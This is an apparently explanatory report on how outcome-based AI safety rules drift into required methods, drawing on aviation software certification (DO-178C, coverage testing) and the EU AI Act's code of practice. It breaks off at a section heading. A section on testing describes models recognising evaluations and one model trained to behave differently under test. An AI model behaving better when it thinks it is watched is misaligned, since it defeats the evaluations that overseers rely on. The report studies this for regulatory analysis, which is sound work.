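# Why outcome-based AI safety rules turn into requirements to use particular methods

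## Outcome rules, method rules and the difficulty of measuring catastrophic AI risk

A safety regulator can tell a company what result to achieve or what methods to use. The first approach is called outcome-based or performance-based regulation. The textbook example is an emissions limit, which lets a factory's owners decide whether to comply by using filters, cleaner fuel or a different process. Lawmakers have applied the same idea to artificial intelligence, where it is appealing because the technology changes quickly and the companies that build it know much more about it than governments do. Such a law might require a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) to keep the risk of a catastrophe acceptably low, and let the developer decide how.

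Under an outcome rule, a developer still has to convince inspectors that it has complied. Researchers who study regulation noticed decades ago that whatever evidence inspectors examine can become the rule in practice, so that a company has to run a particular test even though the law never mentions it. The argument that AI safety rules are going the same way rests largely on the claim that nobody can observe the probability of an AI catastrophe directly, so inspectors have to examine something else.

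### Three kinds of rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which government intervenes. An *outcome rule* applies to the output. It legally requires a result and lets the regulated party choose the means. A *method rule* applies to the work itself and legally requires a specified procedure, test or measure. A *management rule* applies to planning and requires a firm to design, follow and document its own risk management process. Coglianese and Lazer call these performance-based, technology-based and management-based regulation, respectively. Some planning laws require less than a management rule does. Massachusetts, for example, requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for reducing their use, but not to carry it out.

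The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has examples of all three. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point to Article 9(5), which requires that the remaining risk in a high-risk AI system "is judged to be acceptable". That is an outcome rule, though compliance depends on someone's judgment. Article 10 sets requirements for the "statistical properties" of training data. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, class it as prescriptive regulation, which makes it a method rule. They treat the rest of Article 9, which requires a "continuous iterative process" of risk management throughout a system's life, as a management rule. A clearer example of a method rule would be a duty to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities using a named protocol. That example comes from *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues,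 2024), which recommends starting with broad principles and adding such rules later.

So one article of one law contains an outcome rule within a management rule, which is not strange. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) summarises a 2002 workshop in Washington, D.C., where officials from a dozen US agencies met with researchers. The participants saw pure outcome rules and pure method rules as two ends of a spectrum. An outcome rule that sets the performance of a single pump leaves an engineer very little to decide.

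### The documents beneath a statute

A company seldom works from the statute alone. An agency may add binding detail in a *regulation*, and a regulator may then issue *guidance*, which explains how it interprets the rule but is not formally binding. A *template* sets the headings under which companies report. An *audit criterion* is an item on the list that an outside reviewer uses to check a company's work. A *safe harbour* is a provision that protects a party from liability, or presumes its compliance, if it follows a stated framework.

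Of these, guidance and templates are often not binding, and a safe harbour is optional by design, but they still influence what companies do. A box left blank on a template invites questions. An auditor working from a list has little reason to give credit for evidence that is not on it. A lawyer will readily choose a route that the law presumes adequate over one that a court might later find adequate.

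Participants in the 2002 workshop had already seen outcome rules turn into method requirements in other industries. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead report that some firms would rather have instructions than pay to work out their own way to a result, and that governments, trade associations and standards bodies write codes of practice to help them. These codes "sometimes effectively take the form of" the prescriptive standards that outcome rules were supposed to replace. In nuclear regulation, a rule may ask only for an overall level of plant safety yet tie the operator to a prescribed way of modelling that safety, especially where the regulator has to approve the operator's simulation.

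It would be a mistake to conclude that the lower documents are simply a nuisance. May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, tells the story of New Zealand's Building Act of 1991, which replaced detailed building rules with broad objectives. A new authority was to publish "acceptable solutions" as one way to comply, and private certifiers could approve buildings, with local councils bound to accept their certificates. From the mid-1990s many new homes let in water, up to 18,000 of them by some accounts. One official inquiry found, among other faults, that there were no approved methods for keeping buildings weathertight. Builders used cheap new cladding, as the Act entitled them to, and neither councils nor certifiers were able to tell whether it worked. An outcome rule that nobody can check, with no method named beneath it, may come close to being no rule at all.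 (Both inquiries nonetheless wanted to keep the outcome-based approach and repair what surrounded it.)

### A testable definition of drift

*Drift* is the process by which companies come to meet an outcome rule, and officials come to check it, almost only through particular methods that its text does not require. In AI the method is usually a *named evaluation*: a specific test, benchmark or type of study that some document identifies as evidence of compliance. As it stands the definition is too loose to test, because almost any common practice could count. Drift has occurred only if all of the following hold:

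1. The text of the rule allows alternatives.
2. Almost everyone subject to the rule uses the same method.
3. Departing from that method is costly, whatever the safety merit of the alternative.

Reading a rule carefully is enough to tell whether it meets the first condition, which excludes rules that never offered a choice of method. *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, in The Regulatory Review, quotes the White House budget office's objection to calling a rule a "performance standard" when there is "only one feasible way to meet it". Drift, by contrast, removes a choice that the rule originally offered. The second condition can be checked by counting, though there are so few frontier developers that a single exception changes the result.

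The third condition matters most. Companies may all use the same test because it is the best one available, and that is not drift. Whether there is drift depends on what happens to a company that uses another method. Suppose a developer offers a different study that is at least as informative. If the regulator accepts it with no more delay, argument or legal exposure than the usual test would have brought, there is no drift, even if every other company uses the usual test. If the developer must spend months proving that its study is equivalent, while competitors who use the usual test don't have to justify their choice, there is drift. Often no company will have tried an alternative, so the evidence must come indirectly from who carries the burden of proof, what the auditor's list contains and what the safe harbour covers. A regulator's assurance that it welcomes other methods is relevant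 to the first condition but does little to settle the third.

### When outcome rules work

Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, argues that enthusiasm for outcome rules far exceeds the evidence for them, and that they work badly, especially when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. His short summary in The Regulatory Review, *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), describes how Volkswagen evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years. It also describes the first US air bag standard, which relied on crash tests with dummies the size of an average man. Air bags that passed turned out to endanger children and smaller adults. This could have happened without any cheating, because the test measured only part of safety.

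Coglianese and Lazer turn the point into a rough guide for choosing between rules, based on how much it costs government to assess the result and how alike the regulated firms are, both with one another and over time. An outcome rule is workable where assessment is cheap, and a method rule is workable where firms are alike and their technology is stable. Where neither condition holds, the case for a management rule is strongest. Assessment in their sense need not mean direct observation. For example, an official can calculate a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns. An outcome rule for catastrophic AI risk would be practical if an equally dependable formula linked something observable about a model to the probability of disaster.

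Rare disasters were known to be difficult to measure long before AI. The workshop participants in Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead distinguished harms that inspectors can measure, such as smoke, from events such as reactor accidents, where performance "must be predicted". Predictions need models, which cannot cover every scenario and which depend on assumptions about, for example, how people react to a fire alarm. One participant feared "legitimate self-delusion", meaning that firms would interpret their own models generously and in good faith. Others were more hopeful. Some of them thought probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into component events and estimates the probability of each, was most useful where data are scarce, because officials must decide under uncertainty anyway.

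Lawmakers can state which catastrophic outcomes they want AI developers to prevent, but measuring and monitoring the risk is harder for general-purpose models. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than one billion dollars in damage. Coglianese and Crum think the outputs of concern will often be too many, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor. They make an exception for narrow products such as a car's AI-assisted brakes, which can undergo the same test as any other brakes.

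### How much testing would be enough

One might hope to do without prediction by testing a great deal. A little probability theory shows how far that hope goes.

Let *p* be the chance that a single trial ends in failure, and suppose that a developer runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get an upper bound on *p* with 95% confidence, find the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

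(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a hundred trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if there is a single failure. Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators use one in a million as the acceptable yearly risk of death for an individual, while US aviation limits catastrophic failure conditions to one chance in a billion per flight-hour.

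A developer can run three million prompts through a model without great trouble, but that only bounds the failure rate per prompt. A rate of one in a million still permits a thousand failures in every billion prompts, which is too many if any one of them could be a catastrophe. The test would need to bound the chance of a catastrophe in a year of one model's public use, but that would take three million such years, which nobody will ever have.

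Even this calculation is too optimistic, because it is valid only if the trials are independent, resemble real use and would reveal a failure if there were one. Each of these assumptions is in doubt for AI.

Catastrophic AI risk is hard to measure partly because there is no usable record of catastrophes. A test can show only that a model gives dangerous advice or breaks into a simulated network, and someone must then estimate how often this would lead to deaths. Koessler and colleagues point out that there are few past incidents to go on, so these estimates come mostly from modelling and expert judgement. They add that companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might want to misuse them.

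Attackers also search for prompts that get past a model's safeguards, rather than sampling at random. If one prompt in ten million gets past them, a test of three million random prompts would miss all such prompts about 74% of the time. Once a determined attacker finds one, they can reuse it immediately and share it, so its rarity among all possible prompts no longer matters. When a developer retrains a model or connects it to new tools, the result is a new system and, strictly speaking, the count of clean trials returns to zero.

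Test results also depend on *elicitation*, the effort made during a test to bring out everything a model can do. If that effort is weak, a clean record may show only that the testers asked badly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) put the same kind of question to different models in different words, and found that some wordings that drew a strong performance from one model left another near chance.

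The last difficulty, and perhaps the worst, is that models may be able to recognise a test. A team that included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute collected 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked twelve models to tell which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each family of closed models the newest scored highest.

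Li and colleagues say they measured only the ability, and it is less clear whether models act on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence on both sides. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then altered its internal activations so that it behaved under test as it did with real users. This is a possible remedy, but only for testers with access to a model's internals. Another group found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. The review also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

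The evidence that recognition of tests distorts today's results is therefore mixed. Even the possibility of distortion, though, makes the rule of three much less reliable, because more trials reduce random error but not an error common to every trial. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, three million tests that it recognises will accurately measure how it behaves under test, but not how it behaves in use.

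### Capability thresholds in place of risk estimates

Developers have mostly responded by measuring something other than risk. Koessler and colleagues described the options available in 2024. A *risk threshold* directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might forbid a model from raising the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A *capability threshold* describes an ability, such as giving real help towards a biological weapon, beyond which the developer must add safeguards. A *compute threshold* is based on the number of calculations used in training. This number is easy to count but is a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter.

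They recommended defining risk thresholds, using them to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They accepted that risk was the better measure in principle, because harm also depends on how many people want to cause it, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. They also complained that companies were asking whether a capability could lead to disaster without asking how likely that was. But capability tests gave much less uncertain results than risk estimates. A risk threshold also tempts a company to produce a low estimate, which is easier to do when the science is less rigorous.

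By March 2025, capability thresholds were already the most common approach in companies' safety frameworks, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Replacing a risk threshold with a capability threshold is reasonable, but it starts to limit which methods companies can use. One argument Koessler and colleagues give for risk thresholds is that they leave companies free to find their own safety measures, and so may avoid "locking in premature safety measures". A capability threshold is easier to check but gives companies less of that freedom, because they need a test to show that a model can't do a certain thing, and a test is a method. The threshold doesn't specify which test to use, but once a regulator has accepted one developer's test, it can conveniently judge other developers by the same test.

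If risk estimates became good enough, rules might not need to use capabilities as a proxy for risk, and researchers have done substantial work on such estimates since 2024. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a six-step procedure that ends with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, which combines many small estimates into a yearly probability of at least one incident and an expected impact. The small estimates come from human experts and from language models simulating experts. On one risk model the two disagreed. The language models rated the practical usefulness of AI systems that had mastered Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, much lower than the human experts did, on the ground that Cybench contains only puzzles. A companion application, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), estimates cyber risk first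 without AI and then with it, and uses scores on Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench, to indicate what current systems can do.

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to translate the companies' own thresholds into expected harm. Their basic formula multiplies the number of attempted attacks in a year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the harm each success causes. They then subtract the same product for a world without AI to get the harm that AI adds. For cyberattacks, they could anchor the total to an outside estimate of about $500 billion in damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They say they chose illustrative values for the attack volumes, the success probabilities and the effect of releasing a model more or less openly. For biological weapons, they judged the evidence too weak to support any number. For AI systems that speed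 up AI research, they proposed monitoring the rate of AI progress instead of estimating expected harm.

The exercise did show how inconsistent the existing thresholds are. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to additional expected harm, while OpenAI's refers to what a model can do, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. A common unit of harm would reduce this inconsistency, but particular tests would still be needed because the probabilities in these risk models depend on benchmark scores and similar indicators. An auditor who accepted the formula would still have to ask which benchmark was used.

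There is also no agreement on the method as a whole. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" and describes the use of established risk analysis on frontier AI as still comparatively limited. Developers mostly publish their own risk judgements in words rather than numbers. In the 2026 system card (the report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour to "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The change may well have been right, but a regulator cannot compare "low" with a numerical legal limit.

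## Aircraft software: how a failure-rate target became a process standard

Long before lawmakers turned to AI, aviation regulators had to deal with the risk of disasters too rare to test for. When manufacturers began using computers to control flight, regulators already had a safety target expressed as a probability, but nobody could show that a program met it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, kept the target, but for software it accepted evidence of how engineers had written and checked the code.

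### A rule in words and its usual number

Section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers the systems of large aeroplanes. It requires any catastrophic failure condition (one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft) to be "extremely improbable", and it forbids designs in which a single failure could cause one. An FAA circular, whose current version is *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines an extremely improbable condition as one that nobody expects to occur in the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type. For applicants who calculate the probability, the circular gives an average on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less per flight hour.

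The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British officials started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. This gave a limit for systems of one in ten million flight hours. Adding up every hazard to check the total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one in a billion. The figure therefore depends on a round-number guess at how many such conditions an aircraft has.

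The FAA treats the failure-rate target as an aid to engineering judgement. An applicant whose calculations meet the target has still not complied if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA has sometimes openly dropped the outcome rule where it thinks nobody can work out a probability. For example, it exempts certain evacuation equipment from the probability requirement because so many different events can lead to an evacuation. Manufacturers must instead provide particular design features or pass specific reliability demonstrations. But software stayed under the outcome rule, and the required methods came in through guidance.

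### Why no test can reach one in a billion

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would need to run it for about three billion hours without a failure, by the statistical rule of three. This would take about 340,000 years with one system running continuously.

Two papers published in 1993 ruled out most of the ways around this. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered running many copies at once. They used a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, and calculated the expected wait for the first failure. It was 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000, and they thought the cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

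Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe after watching a test. If someone with no prior opinion sees a program run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for a further *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half. After a thousand hours without a failure, the chance of another thousand without one is even, and an even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion hours of failure-free testing first. Anyone who expects a million failure-free hours after testing for a thousand must be relying mostly on what they believed before the test.

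Engineers also repair the faults they find, and they can use statistical models to predict reliability from the lengthening gaps between failures. But the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each further repair takes more testing and improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli fitted a model of this kind to six experimental programs and calculated how long it would take to find just the last bug that had to be removed before each program met the target. Their estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

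Redundancy works well for hardware, so designers might have three teams write separate versions of a program and let the computer take a majority vote. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two versions fail together is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹² per run. At one run per second, that is about 10⁻⁸ per hour, a rate too low to demonstrate by testing the whole system. But programmers tend to find the same problems hard. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Measuring the rate of shared failures directly would take as long as testing the whole system, which the designers had hoped to avoid.

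A method's good track record also gives only limited assurance about the next system. If a method has produced *n* systems that all met the target, and we had no prior opinion of the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next system will meet the target at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one in twelve chance of falling short. The first ten systems would also have to fly for a very long time before anyone knew they had met the target.

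Butler and Finelli called this a "terrible bind" because regulators could either relax the requirement until it was testable or give up on measuring it. Certifiers were aware of the problem. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, head of avionics at the British Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that the agency could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, an aircraft it had certified.

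British nuclear regulators took a different approach. Littlewood and Strigini report that the regulators' draft guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, which pushed designers back towards separate, redundant safety mechanisms.

Faster computers have since eased the problem a little. When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they accepted that engineers could now run much longer tests on emulators. But the value of those tests depends on whether the emulator and the program that checks the results are correct.

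### DO-178C and its objectives

The FAA turned to a standard from RTCA, an American body that develops technical documents for aviation. The first version, DO-178, appeared in 1982. Littlewood and Strigini quote a passage from the standard, as it stood when they wrote, on why it set no numerical limit on software errors. The committee had looked for one and concluded that no existing method gave results trustworthy enough for certification. Their own gloss was harsh. Since nobody could prove the low failure probability, they wrote, certification would go ahead by some other method that was also insufficient. (They later conceded that some people called this a caricature.)

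Two FAA circulars now connect the rule to the standard. In *System Design and Analysis*, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems. Applicants may then use "development assurance", which means planned work to find and correct errors. This work should be more rigorous when the effects of a failure are more severe. For software, the circular refers applicants to *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), known as AC 20-115D, which recognises the current version of the standard, DO-178C, as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance. An applicant who chooses DO-178C should satisfy every objective that applies at the software's level.

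There are five levels, set by the worst that a failure of the software could do. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, counted the objectives at each level in DO-178B, the version of 1992. Set beside the FAA's failure rates, they look like this:

| Level | Worst effect of failure | Tolerated rate per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 66 |
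| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 65 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ (no proof required) | 28 |
| E | None | No limit | None |

The objectives call for plans, documented requirements, reviews, and tests that engineers can trace back to the requirements, but none of them sets a failure rate. Rushby classes the standard as based on objectives rather than prescriptive because it leaves much of the "how" to the engineers. That is fair as a comparison with other software standards. But compared with section 25.1309, which requires only that certain failures hardly ever happen, requiring engineers to write a plan and have someone review it amounts to requiring a procedure.

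Rushby also points out that it is puzzling to use objectives about whether software is correct to meet the table's limits on how often it fails. The higher levels only require more work on correctness. Going from Level B to Level A makes the tolerated failure rate a hundred times lower, but adds only one objective and more checking by people outside the development team.

### One required method: modified condition/decision coverage

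Level A adds one objective, a test criterion called modified condition/decision coverage. Programs branch on decisions, which are built from simpler true-or-false conditions. Engineers must show that changing each condition alone can change the decision. They derive the tests from the requirements and then measure coverage on the code.

Take the decision "A and (B or C)". Three conditions give eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

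| Test | A | B | C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | true | false | false | false |
| 4 | true | false | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The decision's outcome changes in each pair. A decision with *n* independent conditions can take as few as *n* + 1 tests rather than 2ⁿ, so one with ten conditions may need 11 tests instead of 1,024.

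Suppose that a programmer wrote "A and (B or C, but not both)" by mistake. The error appears only when A, B and C are all true, so all four tests still pass, and they still satisfy the criterion for the faulty code. An engineer can therefore fully meet the objective and still miss a fault. How often the fault would matter in flight depends on how often all three conditions are true, which coverage does not measure.

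### The burden on anyone who uses another method

An applicant may propose an alternative to DO-178B, and the FAA's *Alternatives to RTCA/DO-178B for Software in Airborne Systems and Equipment* (2011) set out how. The applicant should describe the intent of each objective it wants to replace and show that the alternative gives the same level of assurance, drawing on industry best practice, research findings or scientific evidence. It should get the FAA's agreement before starting work. The FAA would normally respond with an "issue paper", a document used to negotiate and record what the two sides agree, though a local office could approve some alternatives without one. Late proposals might delay the project, and the FAA warned that authorities in other countries might refuse an alternative it had accepted, which is a serious risk for a manufacturer that sells aircraft worldwide.

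EASA, the European regulator, has a similar arrangement. Under its *AMC 20-115D* (2017), an alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA approves it product by product.

The intent of an objective is hard to describe because, as Rushby observes, the standard mostly leaves it unstated. The coverage criterion, for example, has benefits beyond thorough testing. The tests come from the requirements and must exercise every branch of the code, so meeting the criterion also forces engineers to write very detailed requirements and exposes code that no requirement calls for. A new technique could test just as thoroughly without providing either benefit, so an official might have good reason to hesitate over accepting it.

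Still, an applicant who follows the standard does not have to show that it produces any particular failure rate, but one who departs from it has to prove equivalence to a benchmark that, according to *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014), nobody has publicly measured.

Aviation clearly meets the first of the three conditions for drift, since the text allows alternatives. It very probably meets the third, though the circulars don't quantify the extra work. The second is harder to establish, because the circulars don't include figures on how many applicants have used another method. Rushby described the certification of aircraft software in 2011 as "largely standards-based", and the FAA's guidance on alternatives treated DO-178B as the accepted norm. This suggests that departures from the standard were uncommon, especially wholesale ones.

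### Slow revision and two attempts to widen the choice

RTCA issued DO-178A in 1985, DO-178B in December 1992 and DO-178C in December 2011. The FAA recognised DO-178B within weeks, in January 1993, but took 19 months to recognise DO-178C, in a circular issued in July 2013. It replaced that circular with AC 20-115D in July 2017.

Nineteen years separated the last two versions, but the committees worked for only part of that time. According to *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012), slides from the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins, they started in 2005 and planned to finish in 2008. Under their terms of reference, they were to change the core document as little as possible, and they put new techniques into supplements.

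AC 20-115D also lets a company keep using its DO-178B process for new projects. The process must have no known deficiencies, must have produced certified software at the same level or higher, and must not have changed significantly. If the company changes it significantly, it should move to DO-178C. This spares companies the cost of replacing a process that works, but gives them a reason to avoid significant changes to it.

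One of the supplements, DO-333, covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a program or design has a stated property. Airbus had already replaced some unit tests with proofs on A380 software under the older standard, so at least a large manufacturer could use the route for alternatives to replace part of the process. DO-333 made this easier for later applicants, who could work from published objectives instead of arguing for equivalence from scratch. They still had to apply it together with DO-178C and satisfy the objectives of both. The standard accepted another kind of evidence by adding another list of objectives, so applicants who wanted to use the next new technique would again have to wait for a supplement or argue for equivalence themselves.

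In the second half of the 2010s, specialists from the FAA, NASA and industry tried a more radical approach, drawing up three "Overarching Properties" as an alternative to the long list of objectives. An applicant would show that a system's defined behaviour is what people want (intent), that the implementation matches that definition (correctness), and that anything extra in the implementation does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). The applicant would choose how to show this. The project returned to stating outcomes, although these are properties of a design rather than failure rates, and an official would still have to decide what evidence was enough. The properties have not displaced DO-178C, and the FAA lists AC 20-115D, which recognises that standard, as active.

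### Whether the process delivers the reliability

Defenders of the standard can point to a strong safety record. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error. Daniels, who is otherwise critical, wrote in 2014 that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had attributed the loss of an aircraft carrying passengers to software failure. Software had also prevented many crashes, because the systems that warn pilots of approaching ground depend on it.

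This record is better evidence than the impossibility of testing might suggest. If each of those jets flew 3,000 hours a year, a figure Rushby uses for illustration, together they would fly 66 million hours a year. By the rule of three, half a year without a software-caused crash would put the rate of such crashes for the whole fleet below one in ten million hours, the Concorde budget for all systems together. But the evidence arrives only after the aircraft have flown, and it describes a fleet running many different programs. The same fleet would need 45 years to reach three billion hours.

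The record also depends on what counts as a software failure. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acted on faulty readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software did what its requirements specified. Daniels had earlier noticed this pattern in less deadly incidents, including an A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw. He describes the goal of DO-178B as ensuring that software correctly implements its requirements. A company can meet every objective in the standard and still build an unsafe aircraft if those requirements are wrong. In 2020 Congress passed an Act in response to the crashes, and the FAA's 2024 circular accordingly puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them.

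Where aircraft software is safe, the standard may not be the reason. Rushby thinks the standard is probably effective, because it draws on experience and companies follow it diligently. But he also lists other possible causes: investigators study every accident, a few experienced firms do most of the work, and designs change slowly from one generation of aircraft to the next. Coglianese and Lazer expect method rules to work in similar conditions, when firms are alike and technology is stable. Rushby is also wary of the alternative, which is to let companies write their own arguments for safety. These arguments can be worthless, as an independent review found in the case of a Nimrod military aircraft that crashed in 2006.

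Critics complain that nobody has demonstrated the link between process and reliability. Daniels cites a study of software for the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft, in which automated code analysis found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B. He worries that companies looking for savings will drop an objective that turns out to matter, since nobody knows which ones do. He also proposes an affordable experiment that would have teams verify existing open-source software to each level in turn, then compare the defects found with the effort spent.

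In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini offered a respectable theory of how the link might work. They argued that good practice can be evidence that a program has no faults at all, though not that it has a particular failure rate. In 1993 they had noted that a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives roughly a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If engineers could be 90% confident that the program was free of dangerous faults, the chance of a failure would also be at most 10%, however many hours the fleet flew. That would partly solve Rushby's conundrum, because more work on correctness would raise the confidence. But there is no data to show that following the standard justifies 90% confidence, or any other figure.

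Littlewood and Strigini were dismayed that people cited their work to defend the status quo, arguing that the standard was right not to ask for a one-in-a-billion failure rate if nobody can demonstrate it. However, Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case. Because they cannot do so in every case, he thinks standards are unlikely to include quantification as an explicit objective, and a company that merely follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

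## The EU code of practice: from a duty to mitigate systemic risk to listed evaluation practices

European lawmakers put a broad duty to control risk and a duty to test in the same paragraph of the AI Act, whereas aviation regulators set their numerical target in one document and dealt with software methods in others. A voluntary code of practice now explains how a developer can meet both duties. It has detailed requirements for how developers test, who else must test and what developers report, though it doesn't require any particular benchmark.

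### Two duties in Article 55

Article 55 covers developers of general-purpose AI models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models of this kind. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page reproduces the text, which gives these developers four duties:

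1. to evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by adversarial testing (attacking the model on purpose to find its weaknesses)
2. to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level"
3. to keep track of serious incidents and report them
4. to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure

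The duty to mitigate systemic risks is close to an outcome rule, though the Act doesn't state how much risk may remain. The duty to evaluate is a method rule, even though lawmakers left the protocols unnamed. The statute therefore contained both kinds of rule from the start, and some of the EU's method requirements come from the statute itself rather than from later guidance or habit. Article 55, for example, explicitly requires developers to carry out adversarial testing.

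### What following the code proves

A developer can show that it meets these duties in three ways. A developer that follows a *harmonised standard* (a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request) gains a "presumption of conformity", which means officials start by assuming that it complies, as far as the standard covers the duty. Until such a standard exists, a developer may "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, describe the present code as a tool for this interim, while outside bodies write the standards. A developer that uses neither a standard nor a code must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

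*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that adherence to the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Commentators often wrongly credit the code with the legal effect of a standard. The law firm RPC's *Navigating the AI Act* (2025), for example, says that companies which sign the code and comply with it "will be deemed to comply" with the Act. Other lawyers read the code correctly at the time, for example in *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), on the blog Technology's Legal Edge.

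*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, states in a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the binding text) that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". It also removed a power that might have given codes more legal effect. Under the original Article 56, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission could approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union". Under the current *Article 56*, it only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had already found this code adequate on 1 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*.

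So the code is not a full safe harbour, but signing it has advantages. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, as summarised in the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), enforcement for companies that sign will focus on whether they keep to the code, and adherence may reduce a fine. Companies that do not sign will have to explain how they comply and report their measures, and they may receive more requests for information. Orrick points out that the guidelines give no legal basis for expecting companies to report without being asked. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million (*The AI Act's GPAI Code*).

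### A limit that the developer sets

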